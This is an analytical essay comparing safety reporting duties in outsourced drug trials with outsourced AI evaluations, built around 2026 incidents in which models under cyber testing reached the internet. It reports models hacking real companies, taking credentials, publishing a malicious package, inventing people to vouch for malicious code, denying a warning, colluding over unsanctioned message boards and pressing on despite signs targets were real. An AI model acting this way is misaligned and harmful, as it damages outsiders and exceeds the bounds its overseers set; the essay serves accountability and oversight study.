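# Who must report when outsourced AI safety testing goes wrong: lessons from drug sponsors and contract research organisations

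## Who does what in outsourced drug trials and outsourced AI tests

Outsourced safety testing means that the maker of a product has an outside organisation run some of the tests on it. Drug companies have done this for decades, paying specialist firms to design trials, monitor the hospitals that carry them out and prepare documents for regulators. Similarly, the companies that build the most capable AI models now hire or invite outsiders to test what a new model can do, including what harm it could cause, often before its public release.

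A patient in a drug trial may fall gravely ill. An AI model under test may reach computers that its testers meant to be off limits. This happened in 2026, when a configuration error at the testing firm Irregular gave models internet access during security evaluations. Its chief executive acknowledged the error in EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. When either kind of test goes wrong, someone has to notice the problem and someone has to report it. Drug trials have long-standing rules about who does this, but AI testing has no settled equivalent. Working one out requires terms that cover both fields.

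### The people in a drug trial

A clinical trial gives a drug to human participants to find out whether it works and what harm it does. The sponsor takes responsibility for starting and running the trial. Under the US regulation on drugs still in testing, eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), a sponsor may be a drug company, a university, a government agency or one person. The sponsor leaves the conduct of the trial to investigators, unless one person is both sponsor and investigator. An investigator is the doctor who runs the trial at one site and sees the patients there. A large trial has many sites, so each investigator knows some of the patients well and hears about the rest through the sponsor.

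Many sponsors also hire a contract research organisation (CRO), a firm that carries out some or all of the sponsor's trial duties. A CRO might write the trial plan (the protocol), choose and monitor the sites, or assess the sites' reports. The sponsor can pass on its regulatory duties along with the work through a written transfer of obligations. The international standard for trials, which appears in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), calls CROs "service providers", a term that also covers academic groups. Under that standard, every service provider should report to the sponsor any incident that might affect participants' safety or the trial's results, whatever other duties the contract transfers.

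Two other bodies are not part of this business relationship. The first is an ethics committee (in the United States, usually an institutional review board), whose medical and non-medical members approve the trial before it starts and protect participants' rights and safety while it runs. The second is the regulator, which has legal power over the whole trial. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews the plans and the data, inspects records, and can order a sponsor to suspend a trial.

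### One adverse event, from bedside to regulator

Suppose a participant in a trial of a new drug is admitted to hospital with severe liver damage. This is an adverse event, which means any unfavourable medical occurrence in someone who has received the drug, whether or not the drug caused it. The hospital admission makes it a serious adverse event, as would death, a threat to life or lasting disability.

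The investigator sees to the patient's care and then reports the event to the sponsor, even if the investigator believes it has nothing to do with the drug. The investigator must also include a view on whether the drug could be the cause. The protocol can allow some exceptions, but investigators otherwise have little discretion, because a doctor at one site may see only one case of liver damage, while the sponsor can compare it with data from every other patient in the trial.

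Under the eCFR rules, a single case can be enough to suggest that a drug caused an event if the event is uncommon and known as a typical effect of drugs, such as liver injury. A heart attack in a trial of elderly patients is harder to interpret because some of them would have had one anyway. Such events suggest a causal link only when the pooled figures show more of them among people taking the drug than among the controls, a pattern no single investigator could see.

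The sponsor must now decide whether the event is serious, whether there is evidence that the drug caused it, and whether it was unexpected. Each investigator receives a brochure from the sponsor on the drug's known risks, and an event counts as unexpected if the brochure does not list it, or does not list it at that severity. If the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, for example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected. Our patient's case meets all three tests, so the sponsor must send a safety report to the FDA and to every investigator using the drug, along with an analysis of any similar reports it has made before. If the sponsor has transferred this duty to a CRO, the CRO's staff assess the event and send the report.

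The investigator must also tell the ethics committee about unanticipated problems that put participants "or others" at risk. Under the European Medicines Agency text, participants should hear about anything that might change their minds about staying in the trial. A sponsor that files a safety report does not have to admit that the drug caused the event, and may continue to deny it. Without that provision, sponsors would have a motive to delay reporting until they were sure of the cause.

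By this point the sponsor, the regulator, the ethics committee and many doctors know about the liver damage, but none of these steps involves telling the public.

### The people in an AI test

The developer is the company that builds the model under test, and the evaluator is the outside organisation that tests it. Some evaluators are paid contractors, such as Irregular, whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). Others are non-profits, of which METR is the best known. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR has begun to receive employee-like access at Anthropic and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Governments also run testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

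The boundaries between kinds of evaluator are somewhat blurred. Apollo Research, another prominent evaluator, is a public-benefit company, according to a summary of CNBC's reporting by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026). Still, the kind of evaluator is likely to affect what happens after an incident. A contractor has to keep its client, while a non-profit that has promised to publish is answerable to its readers. A government institute is part of the state, so at least one public body knows about an incident in one of its tests as soon as the institute's staff notice it.

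Evaluators can report only what their access lets them see, and that access also varies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe a range from "black-box" access, where the evaluator can only put questions to the model and read its output, to "white-box" access, where the evaluator can inspect and retrain the model. They find that many evaluators have access near the black-box end of this range and little time. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

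An affected outsider is a person or organisation that a test harms or targets without their consent, such as a company whose server a model breaks into. Drug trials have no close equivalent. The people most at risk in a trial have signed a consent form, have a doctor monitoring them and know whom to call, while an affected outsider has none of these safeguards and may not know that a test was under way.

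In a US drug trial, the public body that would receive a report is well known. In AI testing it could be a regulator, a cybersecurity agency or a government testing institute, depending on the country and on what happened, and in some cases there could be no such body. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of a data-training start-up, said, according to 凤凰网, that developers currently have no legal obligation to disclose test results but have an incentive to disclose some of them to get ahead of legislators and regulators. His summary is not a legal opinion, but it gives a fair idea of how people in the industry saw the matter in August 2026.

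### Why developers use outside testers, and why they lower the safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, gives three reasons for using outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's own work, for instance by re-running a test on which the model scored just below a danger threshold. They can study the same question with different methods, which may turn up problems the in-house team was not looking for. They can also supply expertise the developer lacks, particularly in specialised or classified fields. The Forum adds that outside assessment complements internal testing and does not replace it.

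Anthropic also cites trust as a reason. It wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but it cannot publish all the relevant information because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to let evaluators examine the material and report their conclusions. If evaluators are in effect doing this on the public's behalf, it matters a great deal whether they are free to speak when the test itself goes wrong.

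Outsourced testing also has drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues list the risk of leaks and the demands on the developer's staff, though they think safeguards borrowed from other industries could deal with both. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, so competing developers end up using the same ones. One defect at a testing firm could then affect the tests of several clients (a shared fault).

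Many of these tests require the developer to switch off protections that ordinary users would meet. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, block others. If an evaluator asks such a model to help with a cyberattack, its refusal does not show whether it could have helped, which is usually what the evaluator was hired to find out. Because guardrails can hide a model's full capabilities, as Charnock and colleagues point out, evaluators may work with "helpful-only" versions that do not refuse, and with the classifiers disabled. Comparing the results with those from the protected model also gives an estimate of how effective the filters are.

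In July 2026, OpenAI turned off its production refusal classifiers to measure its models' hacking ability, according to *从OpenAI到Meta的连续“失控* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The reasoning is sound, but it leaves a model least restrained during the tests that ask it to do dangerous things. Safety then depends almost entirely on how well the test environment contains the model.

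### Testing incidents and alarming findings

A testing incident occurs when a test causes harm outside its bounds, leaks protected material or yields invalid results. Harm to outsiders is the easiest to recognise because someone is the victim. The standard example is a model that breaks into a real company's systems while attempting an exercise.

Leaks are less visible. An evaluator may hold notes on how to get round a model's safeguards, or may be able to infer details of the model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words. Charnock and colleagues also point out that an evaluator with several clients could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

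Invalid results are even easier to miss, because nobody is hurt at the time. The harm comes later, if a developer relies on a false negative (a dangerous ability that the test failed to detect) and releases the model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that repeating a test often exposes errors in how the original team ran it. It also warns of tests that measure the wrong thing, such as a weapons test that mostly captures textbook biology. The corresponding concept in drug trials is data integrity, which means that data are accurate, complete, secure and traceable enough for their purpose. Under the European Medicines Agency text, sponsors should have procedures for reporting security breaches that significantly affect trial data. They should also notify the regulator or the ethics committee, as local rules require, of serious breaches of the rules that are likely to make results unreliable.

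One event can fall under more than one of these headings. For example, a model that gets onto the internet during a test might damage someone's server and also look up the answers.

An incident differs from an alarming finding in where the effects occur, however frightening the behaviour may be. If a model writes a working attack against a dummy server inside a sealed environment, the result may be very worrying, but the test has worked as intended. It becomes an incident if the model uses the same attack on a stranger's server. Drug regulators draw a comparable line. When a trial sets out to count deaths, the sponsor ordinarily reports them as the protocol specifies and does not file a separate safety report for each one, unless there is evidence that the drug caused it. A developer may well have a duty to report an alarming finding to somebody, but that duty concerns the model and would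 exist even if every test ran perfectly.

### Four acts under one word

People who say that a company "failed to report" an incident could mean any of four things.

Detecting means noticing that something has happened and recognising what it is. In the liver case, the investigator did this at the bedside. In an AI test, the evidence may be split between the evaluator, who runs the environment, and the developer, who holds records of what the model did. The affected outsider may notice before either of them.

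In AI testing, notifying the other party can mean either the evaluator telling the developer or the developer telling the evaluator. In drug trials, by contrast, the site reports serious adverse events to the sponsor. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic alerted Irregular after the Irregular error, while Irregular told Meta about Meta's own case. Any affected outsider is another party to notify, and the only one without a contract that might entitle them to be told.

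Notifying an authority means telling a public body with some power to act, as the sponsor did when it wrote to the FDA. Disclosing means making the event public.

Any of these can happen without the others. A contractor might tell its client within the hour and then find that a confidentiality agreement forbids it to tell anyone else. A developer might publish a frank account of an incident before anyone has contacted the company whose server was affected. In both cases some parties have been told and others have not, so there is no simple answer to whether the incident was reported.

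We have to ask separately, for each act, who owes it, to whom, and by when. A reporting clock determines the deadline. It is the time a rule allows for a report, counted from when a person specified in the rule becomes aware of the event. Two organisations that share a test may become aware of an event on different days, so the deadline depends on whose awareness starts the clock.

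## The AI testing incidents of 2026 and who reported them

In the first seven months of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations while taking hacking tests that Irregular had built. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The targets were fictional and the models were not supposed to use the internet, but the machines they were using were connected to it. When the models searched for the fictional targets, they found real organisations' systems instead.

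According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July. The news then took about eight weeks to pass from company to company and reach the public.

### OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's search

The discovery began with a separate incident in July, when several OpenAI models escaped from a test environment that should have isolated them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (Willison, 2026), a programmer's running collection of such cases, describes five days of intrusion ending on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI published its own account on 21 July.

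That account prompted Anthropic to check whether its Claude models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff worked from transcripts, step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. They started on Thursday 23 July, stopped all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. On Monday 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the three organisations that Claude had broken into. It published its findings on 30 July.

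The incident Anthropic considers the most serious of the three spanned four separate runs. Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

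None of the three organisations had contacted Anthropic. The two that it managed to reach at first had not noticed anything.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company's security work had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but mostly it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Monitoring at two companies had missed these cases, and they would probably not have come to light if OpenAI, a competitor, had not decided to publish. OpenAI had no obligation to Anthropic to do so, although its disclosure was perhaps not fully voluntary, because Hugging Face had made the attack public five days earlier.

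Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, when they came across a set of runs with internet access that the search had overlooked. The discovery was therefore again partly due to an outsider. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September. By then it had widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million of them for closer review in a first scan, and found no other case as severe.

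### What Irregular's other clients did

Learning about Claude gave Irregular reason to check the tests it had run for other developers. It told OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) published its account on 4 August. The incident closely resembled one of Anthropic's. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website and used credentials it found to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, though its audit was unfinished. OpenAI added that "affected third parties were notified", which does not specify who told them or when.

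Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, after the news site The Information first reported it. Willison records that a Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said that the model, Muse Spark, had exploited a vulnerability at another company.

Google took much longer. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May, and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had approached it. According to Sabin's *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (2026), Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that her team had contacted the affected organisations, but her statement did not say when.

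According to the Journal, as quoted by Willison, Google said it had kept silent because the incidents did not warrant public disclosure. Google said the model had not harmed the companies and had ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that the company was real. This is a weak reason. Anthropic's research model also stopped when it reached that conclusion, and Anthropic published the case within a week of finding it. A company whose systems an intruder has entered usually has to find out what was taken, even if nothing was. Google was also judging the seriousness of its own incidents, and no outside party was in a position to disagree.

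Irregular could have told the public about a fourth affected client sooner. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the firm had been asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was ongoing and that the firm could not "go into further details". Irregular later said it had told all the relevant developers in late July, so it already knew that Google was the fourth. The public did not learn this for another six weeks. Client confidentiality may well explain the refusal, although Irregular did not give that as its reason.

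### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in the same weeks, with a different cause. The models' task was to break into a cyber range, a simulated network built for the purpose. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

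AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations or otherwise outside the bounds of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and invented people to vouch for the code. The project's maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no real-world harm from the 19 actions, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

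The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour it had stopped every run. This was far quicker than anything in the Irregular cases, but AISI was somewhat lucky, because the alert came from general security monitoring and nobody had set up a system to watch the evaluation itself. A member of the public had already warned on the project's page that the code was malware, and the agent, which was still running, posted a denial. The person who gave the warning had no way of knowing that the attack came from a government test.

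AISI took longer to tell the developers than to stop the test. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detection, and published the next day. Neither AISI nor Anthropic has given the date Anthropic found out, although its model accounted for most of the behaviour. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub and worked with it to alert the users the agents had approached.

### How long each step took

The table lists the incidents in outsourced tests. Irregular has not said when it found each client's case, so the delays for OpenAI, Meta and Google are counted from the day each developer was told.

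| Event | Detection | Detector | Notification | Disclosure | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Anthropic incidents at Irregular, from April | 24 July | Anthropic | Irregular and victims, from 27 July | 30 July | 6 days from detection |
| Fourth Anthropic incident at Irregular, January | August | Anthropic | Victims, by 9 September | 9 September | 9 to 39 days from detection |
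| OpenAI incident at Irregular, date not given | By 29 July | Irregular | OpenAI, 29 July | 4 August | 6 days from notification |
| Meta incident at Irregular, date not given | By late July | Irregular | Meta, late July | 5 August | About 1 week from notification |
| Three Google incidents at Irregular, May | By late July | Irregular | Google, late July | 18 September | About 7 weeks from notification |
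| AISI's tests, 25 to 28 July | 28 July | AISI | OpenAI, 3 August; GitHub, before publication | 4 August | 7 days from detection |

In the Irregular cases with known dates, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the incidents. Anthropic's earliest April incident went undetected for 12 to 16 weeks, depending on the day in April it occurred, and its January incident for six to eight months. Google's May incidents went undetected for roughly two to three months. Three of the four developers went public within about a week of learning what had happened, so a rule requiring them to report within a week of finding out would have changed very little for them. Google, the fourth, would have had to report sooner, but the rule would not have shortened the months before the incidents were detected.

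Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests on 23 July but did not tell Irregular until 27 July. If other developers' tests were running in the same environment over that weekend, their models could still have reached the internet. No company has said whether any such tests were running.

### Where the accounts conflict

Several basic facts, including the dates, remain in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, dates the incidents at all four companies to May. Google's account agrees, but Anthropic says one of its incidents happened in January and another in April. OpenAI and Meta have given no dates for theirs. If the same misconfiguration caused all the incidents, it persisted or recurred over at least three months.

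The incidents can be counted individually or by their shared cause. Irregular's spokesperson told Martin that the cases known in August were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", and the firm later said the same of Google's. Constantin accepts this and argues that the problem is therefore one of managing a supplier, not of model capability, as it would be if four developers had each lost control of a model. The developers' own figures add up to nine incidents: four at Anthropic, three at Google and one each at OpenAI and Meta. Both ways of counting are reasonable, because there was one fault to repair but each organisation that a model broke into had its own damage to assess.

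We do not know how many such organisations there were. The developers have not named them, and the same company could appear in more than one account, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. Some organisations may also be uncounted. In the PyPI case, Anthropic counts one affected organisation, the security company, but 15 systems ran the package and Anthropic has not said who owned the rest.

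It is also unclear whose mistake the internet connection was. Meta called it a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic attributed it to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, and listed precautions that either company could have taken, such as checking every route to the internet before a test. An anonymous source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that the evaluations typically had internet access. A single unnamed source is weak evidence, but if the source is right, part of the fault lay in the parties' incomplete agreement, and inspecting Irregular's settings alone would not have revealed it.

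Irregular's spokesperson stressed that the incidents did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action". Martin pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" to which Claude went to publish its package. Anthropic has since changed its diagnosis of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), because Claude had been told that it was in a simulation and appeared to believe it.

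By September, researchers at Anthropic had re-run Mythos 5 from points partway through the transcript, adding clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. It says it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed", and that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly.

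I would not count this against quick disclosure.

The July post described the events correctly, which is what the affected organisations needed to know. Its errors were mainly about the cause. Drug sponsors also have to report before the cause is settled.

A smaller dispute concerns who stopped the malicious package. Anthropic credits PyPI's own security systems with removing it. In his newsletter, *Edition 14*, the journalist Hakan (2026) links to his article in the newspaper Der Standard, which credits a man from Vienna. Both could be true if the man's report led to the removal. Anthropic's post did not name the package, but Hakan describes how someone outside the companies identified it, apparently within weeks of the post.

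### Irregular's postmortem and its critics

Irregular published its own postmortem on 14 August, according to Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), which is openly hostile to the firm. Effort reports that the postmortem covered the clash between fictional and real domain names and the fixes Irregular had made, and that the firm maintained it had not known the models had internet access.

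*This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026), an article for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reported that critics were calling the firm's damage report "marketing spin" and accused Irregular of refusing to share how bad the problem was. Blaze Media is a partisan source, and "marketing spin" is more of an insult than an argument. But the complaint about scale had some merit, because Google's three incidents were still secret when the article appeared on 23 August.

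Irregular gave its fullest public answer in September, when a spokesperson told Sabin that the relevant developers had all heard about the fault in late July and that the firm had resolved all known issues on its side weeks earlier. That is a fair reply to the suspicion that Irregular hid the fault from its clients, but outsiders still can't tell from it how many tests ran with an open connection, or for how long.

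METR (2026) wrote on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update.

### Incidents in the developers' own tests and training

Outsourcing cannot explain all of the year's incidents, because some happened in the developers' own tests and training. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, but it did not name the sites. Two sources told The New York Times, which Willison quotes, that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them.

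Outsiders discovered several of the incidents at OpenAI. Willison lists a September report by four independent researchers, who found that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through public wikis. Three of the four then reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software registry, in May, and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and found edits and heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents, along with failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. The edits appear to have started on 12 May, nearly five months before the foundation's findings became public in early October.

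Some of these incidents happened while OpenAI was training models, before there was a finished model to test. The difference hardly matters to the owner of a wiki, but a reporting rule that covered only evaluations would miss these cases.

### Whether METR's reviews have appeared

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all asked METR for an independent view, but so far only the review of OpenAI's incident seems to have been published. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August and covers the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced it. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that around 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to collaborate, and about 700 of them took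 part in the attack.

METR (2026) states in the full report that OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and that it excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's planned repairs. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The dates matter to the question of who should have reported what. Jackson and Ford write that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, the first in late May, a month before the period METR investigated, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board.

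The terms for the Claude incidents look more generous. Anthropic announced in September that METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. Eight weeks after the announcement was early November, but METR does not appear to have published a report on the incidents by early December.

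On 5 November, METR did publish *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addresses the separate question of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions. If an incident report were published on similar terms, readers might learn the verdict but be unable to check much of the reasoning.

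AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its incident and that the two were still settling the scope. As of mid-November, AISI (2026) listed two follow-ups of its own, one on 1 October about the security of its tests and one on 23 October about the models' behaviour, but no METR review. The public record of the Irregular and AISI incidents therefore still consists largely of what the organisations involved have chosen to disclose, and what reporters and a few outsiders have found.

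## Which duties a sponsor can hand to a contractor

Drug regulators have seen disputes about blame like the one that followed the Irregular incidents. In 2010 Leslie Ball, who headed the FDA division that inspects clinical trials, complained of "a lot of finger-pointing when things go wrong", according to Pink Sheet's *CROs Look Towards Pre-Emptive Standards As FDA Guidance Looms*. She said sponsors would blame their CROs, and the CROs would blame whichever vendor had taken over some of the work.

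A company can be responsible for a task in several senses. Suppose a sponsor pays a CRO to review the safety reports that come in from trial sites. The CRO's doctors do the task. If a report that should have gone to the FDA never arrives, the company that must explain this to the FDA answers for the task. The company that must compensate a patient or business partner for any resulting loss is liable.

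A contract can easily change who does the work. It may also change who answers to the regulator, depending on where the trial takes place. The courts largely decide liability, or arbitrators do if the parties have agreed to use them.

### The US rule on transferring obligations

Under the US regulation on drugs still in testing (21 CFR 312.52), a sponsor may transfer any or all of its obligations to a contract research organisation (CRO), but it must describe the transfer in writing. If it transfers only some obligations, it must describe each one, and it keeps any that it doesn't describe. If it transfers all of them, a general statement is enough, so a broadly worded contract can transfer an obligation that a detailed one leaves out.

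A CRO that takes on a sponsor's obligation must follow the same regulations as the sponsor and faces the same regulatory action if it fails to. Unlike a contractor under an ordinary service contract, it answers for poor work to the FDA as well as to its client.

The FDA also learns about the transfer before the trial starts, because the sponsor's application must name the CRO and list the obligations the CRO has taken on, according to FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. The application must also name the people responsible for monitoring the trial and for evaluating safety information. If a report is not sent, an inspector can look up who had agreed to send it.

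The sponsor keeps any duty it does not transfer to the contractor, so every duty formally belongs to one of the two companies. A duty can still be neglected if the sponsor's staff don't realise they have kept it. Ann Meeker O'Connell, then an FDA official, named unclear transfers as a source of problems for sponsors (Outsourcing-Pharma, *Sponsors and CROs both have key role in quality; FDA*, 2011).

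The regulation is less clear about whether a sponsor still answers for an obligation that it has properly transferred. Section 312.52 refers to the transfer of "responsibility", which suggests that the sponsor no longer has any for that obligation. But Kenneth Getz, who studies drug development at Tufts, wrote in Applied Clinical Trials' *Ominous Clouds Over Outsourcing* (2010) that people in the industry had always assumed the FDA would hold the sponsor ultimately responsible for the conduct of the trial and the quality of the data, whatever the contract said.

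### The European and international rules

Under Article 71 of the EU Clinical Trials Regulation, a sponsor may delegate any or all of its tasks by written contract, but it remains responsible, particularly for participants' safety and the reliability of the data. An American sponsor, by contrast, can transfer the obligations themselves. A CRO that neglects a delegated task in Europe may still be sued or prosecuted, because Article 75 does not affect the civil and criminal liability of sponsors, investigators and contractors.

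Article 72 covers trials with more than one sponsor, such as two universities. Each has all of a sponsor's responsibilities unless they divide them by written contract, and any responsibility they don't assign belongs to all of them. A European sponsor can therefore pass responsibility to a co-sponsor but not to a contractor. This seems reasonable, because a co-sponsor has accepted the role of sponsor with the regulator, while a contractor has only agreed to do some of the work.

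The international standard, ICH E6(R3), is close to the EU position. A sponsor may hand over its activities but keeps ultimate responsibility for them. The main part of the standard took effect in the EU in July 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency, and a second annex follows in January 2027.

Much of the standard's advice on outsourcing covers what the sponsor should do before and after hiring a contractor. According to UCSF's summary, *ICH-GCP E6(R3) Service Providers* (2026), the parties should put their agreement in writing before work starts and define who does what and how to report incidents. The sponsor should also check that the contractor's quality systems are good enough for the job, including those for training staff, protecting data and dealing with problems.

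The sponsor's oversight has to extend to important work that the contractor subcontracts. Otherwise a sponsor could supervise its CRO closely but know nothing about the laboratory the CRO hired to analyse blood samples. The standard encourages sponsors to focus on the risks, and does not require them to scrutinise everything equally.

### A contract for "safety monitoring"

Suppose a contract gives the CRO "safety monitoring" but does not mention reporting to the regulator. A patient in the trial develops severe liver damage, and the CRO's doctors conclude that the drug may have caused it. They file their assessment, but nobody tells the FDA.

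On a narrow reading of the clause, the CRO has done what it agreed to. The US regulation treats reviewing the safety evidence and reporting to the FDA as separate duties, although they appear in the same paragraph. The contract covers at most the review. The duty to report therefore stayed with the sponsor, which has broken the rule even if its staff never saw the assessment.

The sponsor might reply that both companies must have understood "safety monitoring" to include the report, since nobody would pay for a safety review whose results went unused. If the FDA accepted this, the CRO would face the same action as a sponsor that had failed to report. But the argument looks weak, because a sponsor that transfers only some obligations has to describe each one, and that requirement is meant to prevent disputes about what the parties must have understood.

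The CRO could try to read the clause even more narrowly. In the US regulation, "monitoring" often means supervising how the sites run the trial rather than looking for harm in the safety data. A CRO that had sent people to inspect the sites' records might say it never agreed to assess liver damage.

In the EU, the sponsor is responsible to the regulator under all of these readings. The European rule is better in this respect, because the regulator does not have to interpret the contract before deciding whom to pursue. The wording still matters between the two companies, for example if the sponsor wants the CRO to cover its losses. The rule does not ensure that anyone sends the report, however, so the contract has to be more specific about who does. It could require the CRO to assess every serious adverse event and send each assessment to a named person at the sponsor, who would be responsible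 for reporting to the regulator.

### The ceftobiprole warning letters

The FDA warned both a sponsor and its CRO over trials of ceftobiprole, an antibiotic for serious skin infections. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) was developing the drug with the Swiss company Basilea, and ICON, a large CRO based in Dublin, managed two of the trials between 2004 and 2006. In August 2009 the FDA sent J&J a warning letter, a formal notice that a company has broken the rules and must explain how it will correct the violations. It sent ICON one in November.

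J&J's letter covered four kinds of failure, according to PharmaTimes' *FDA warns J&J over ceftobiprole trial violations* (2009):

- J&J had not ensured proper monitoring, and investigators had kept poor records of patients and of the drug.
- It had not ensured that the trials followed their plans. At one site, monitors did not make sure that staff followed the procedures for blinding, which means hiding who is receiving which treatment.
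- It had not made investigators comply with the rules. Patients at one site did not all start treatment on the day they were assigned to it, as they should have.
- It had chosen unqualified investigators. One doctor took part even though the report of a visit before the trial had said "not recommended".

Some of these failures were dangerous. In one case, nine patients should have started treatment on the same day, but some waited up to 11 days, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Drug maker bends space-time continuum!* (2009), a mocking but detailed blog post about the letter. The FDA believed the delay had put these patients at greater risk of sepsis and death. Staff had also used single-dose vials for more than one patient.

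FDAnews' *Failure to Follow Protocol Cited in Warning to Icon* (2010) reported that the FDA faulted ICON for not following the trial protocols and for inadequate monitoring. Much of this overlapped with its letter to J&J. According to Pink Sheet's *J&J-Sponsored Antibiotic Trial Cited In Second Warning Letter*, the FDA wrote in both letters that ineligible patients had been enrolled and that monitors had missed an obvious warning sign in the records, where site staff had repeatedly recorded giving the drug to different patients at exactly the same time.

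Getz describes ICON's letter as the first the FDA had sent to a CRO over duties delegated by a sponsor. It showed that CROs really could face regulatory action under section 312.52. J&J also received a letter about monitoring, and it is not obvious why if responsibility for monitoring had passed to ICON. The contract may have left part of the work with J&J. More likely, the FDA thought that a sponsor that hands over monitoring must still make sure it is done properly.

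Later enforcement fits the second explanation. *Sponsors need to maintain robust oversight of CROs* (Eglovitch, 2022) quotes lawyers who say that poor oversight of contractors is a common violation in the FDA's letters to sponsors. American practice therefore seems closer to the European rule than the wording of section 312.52 suggests, except that the FDA can also pursue the CRO.

J&J received the FDA's inspection findings in June 2008, well over a year after the trials had ended, and the warning letter followed 14 months later. Both came too late to help the patients who had waited for treatment.

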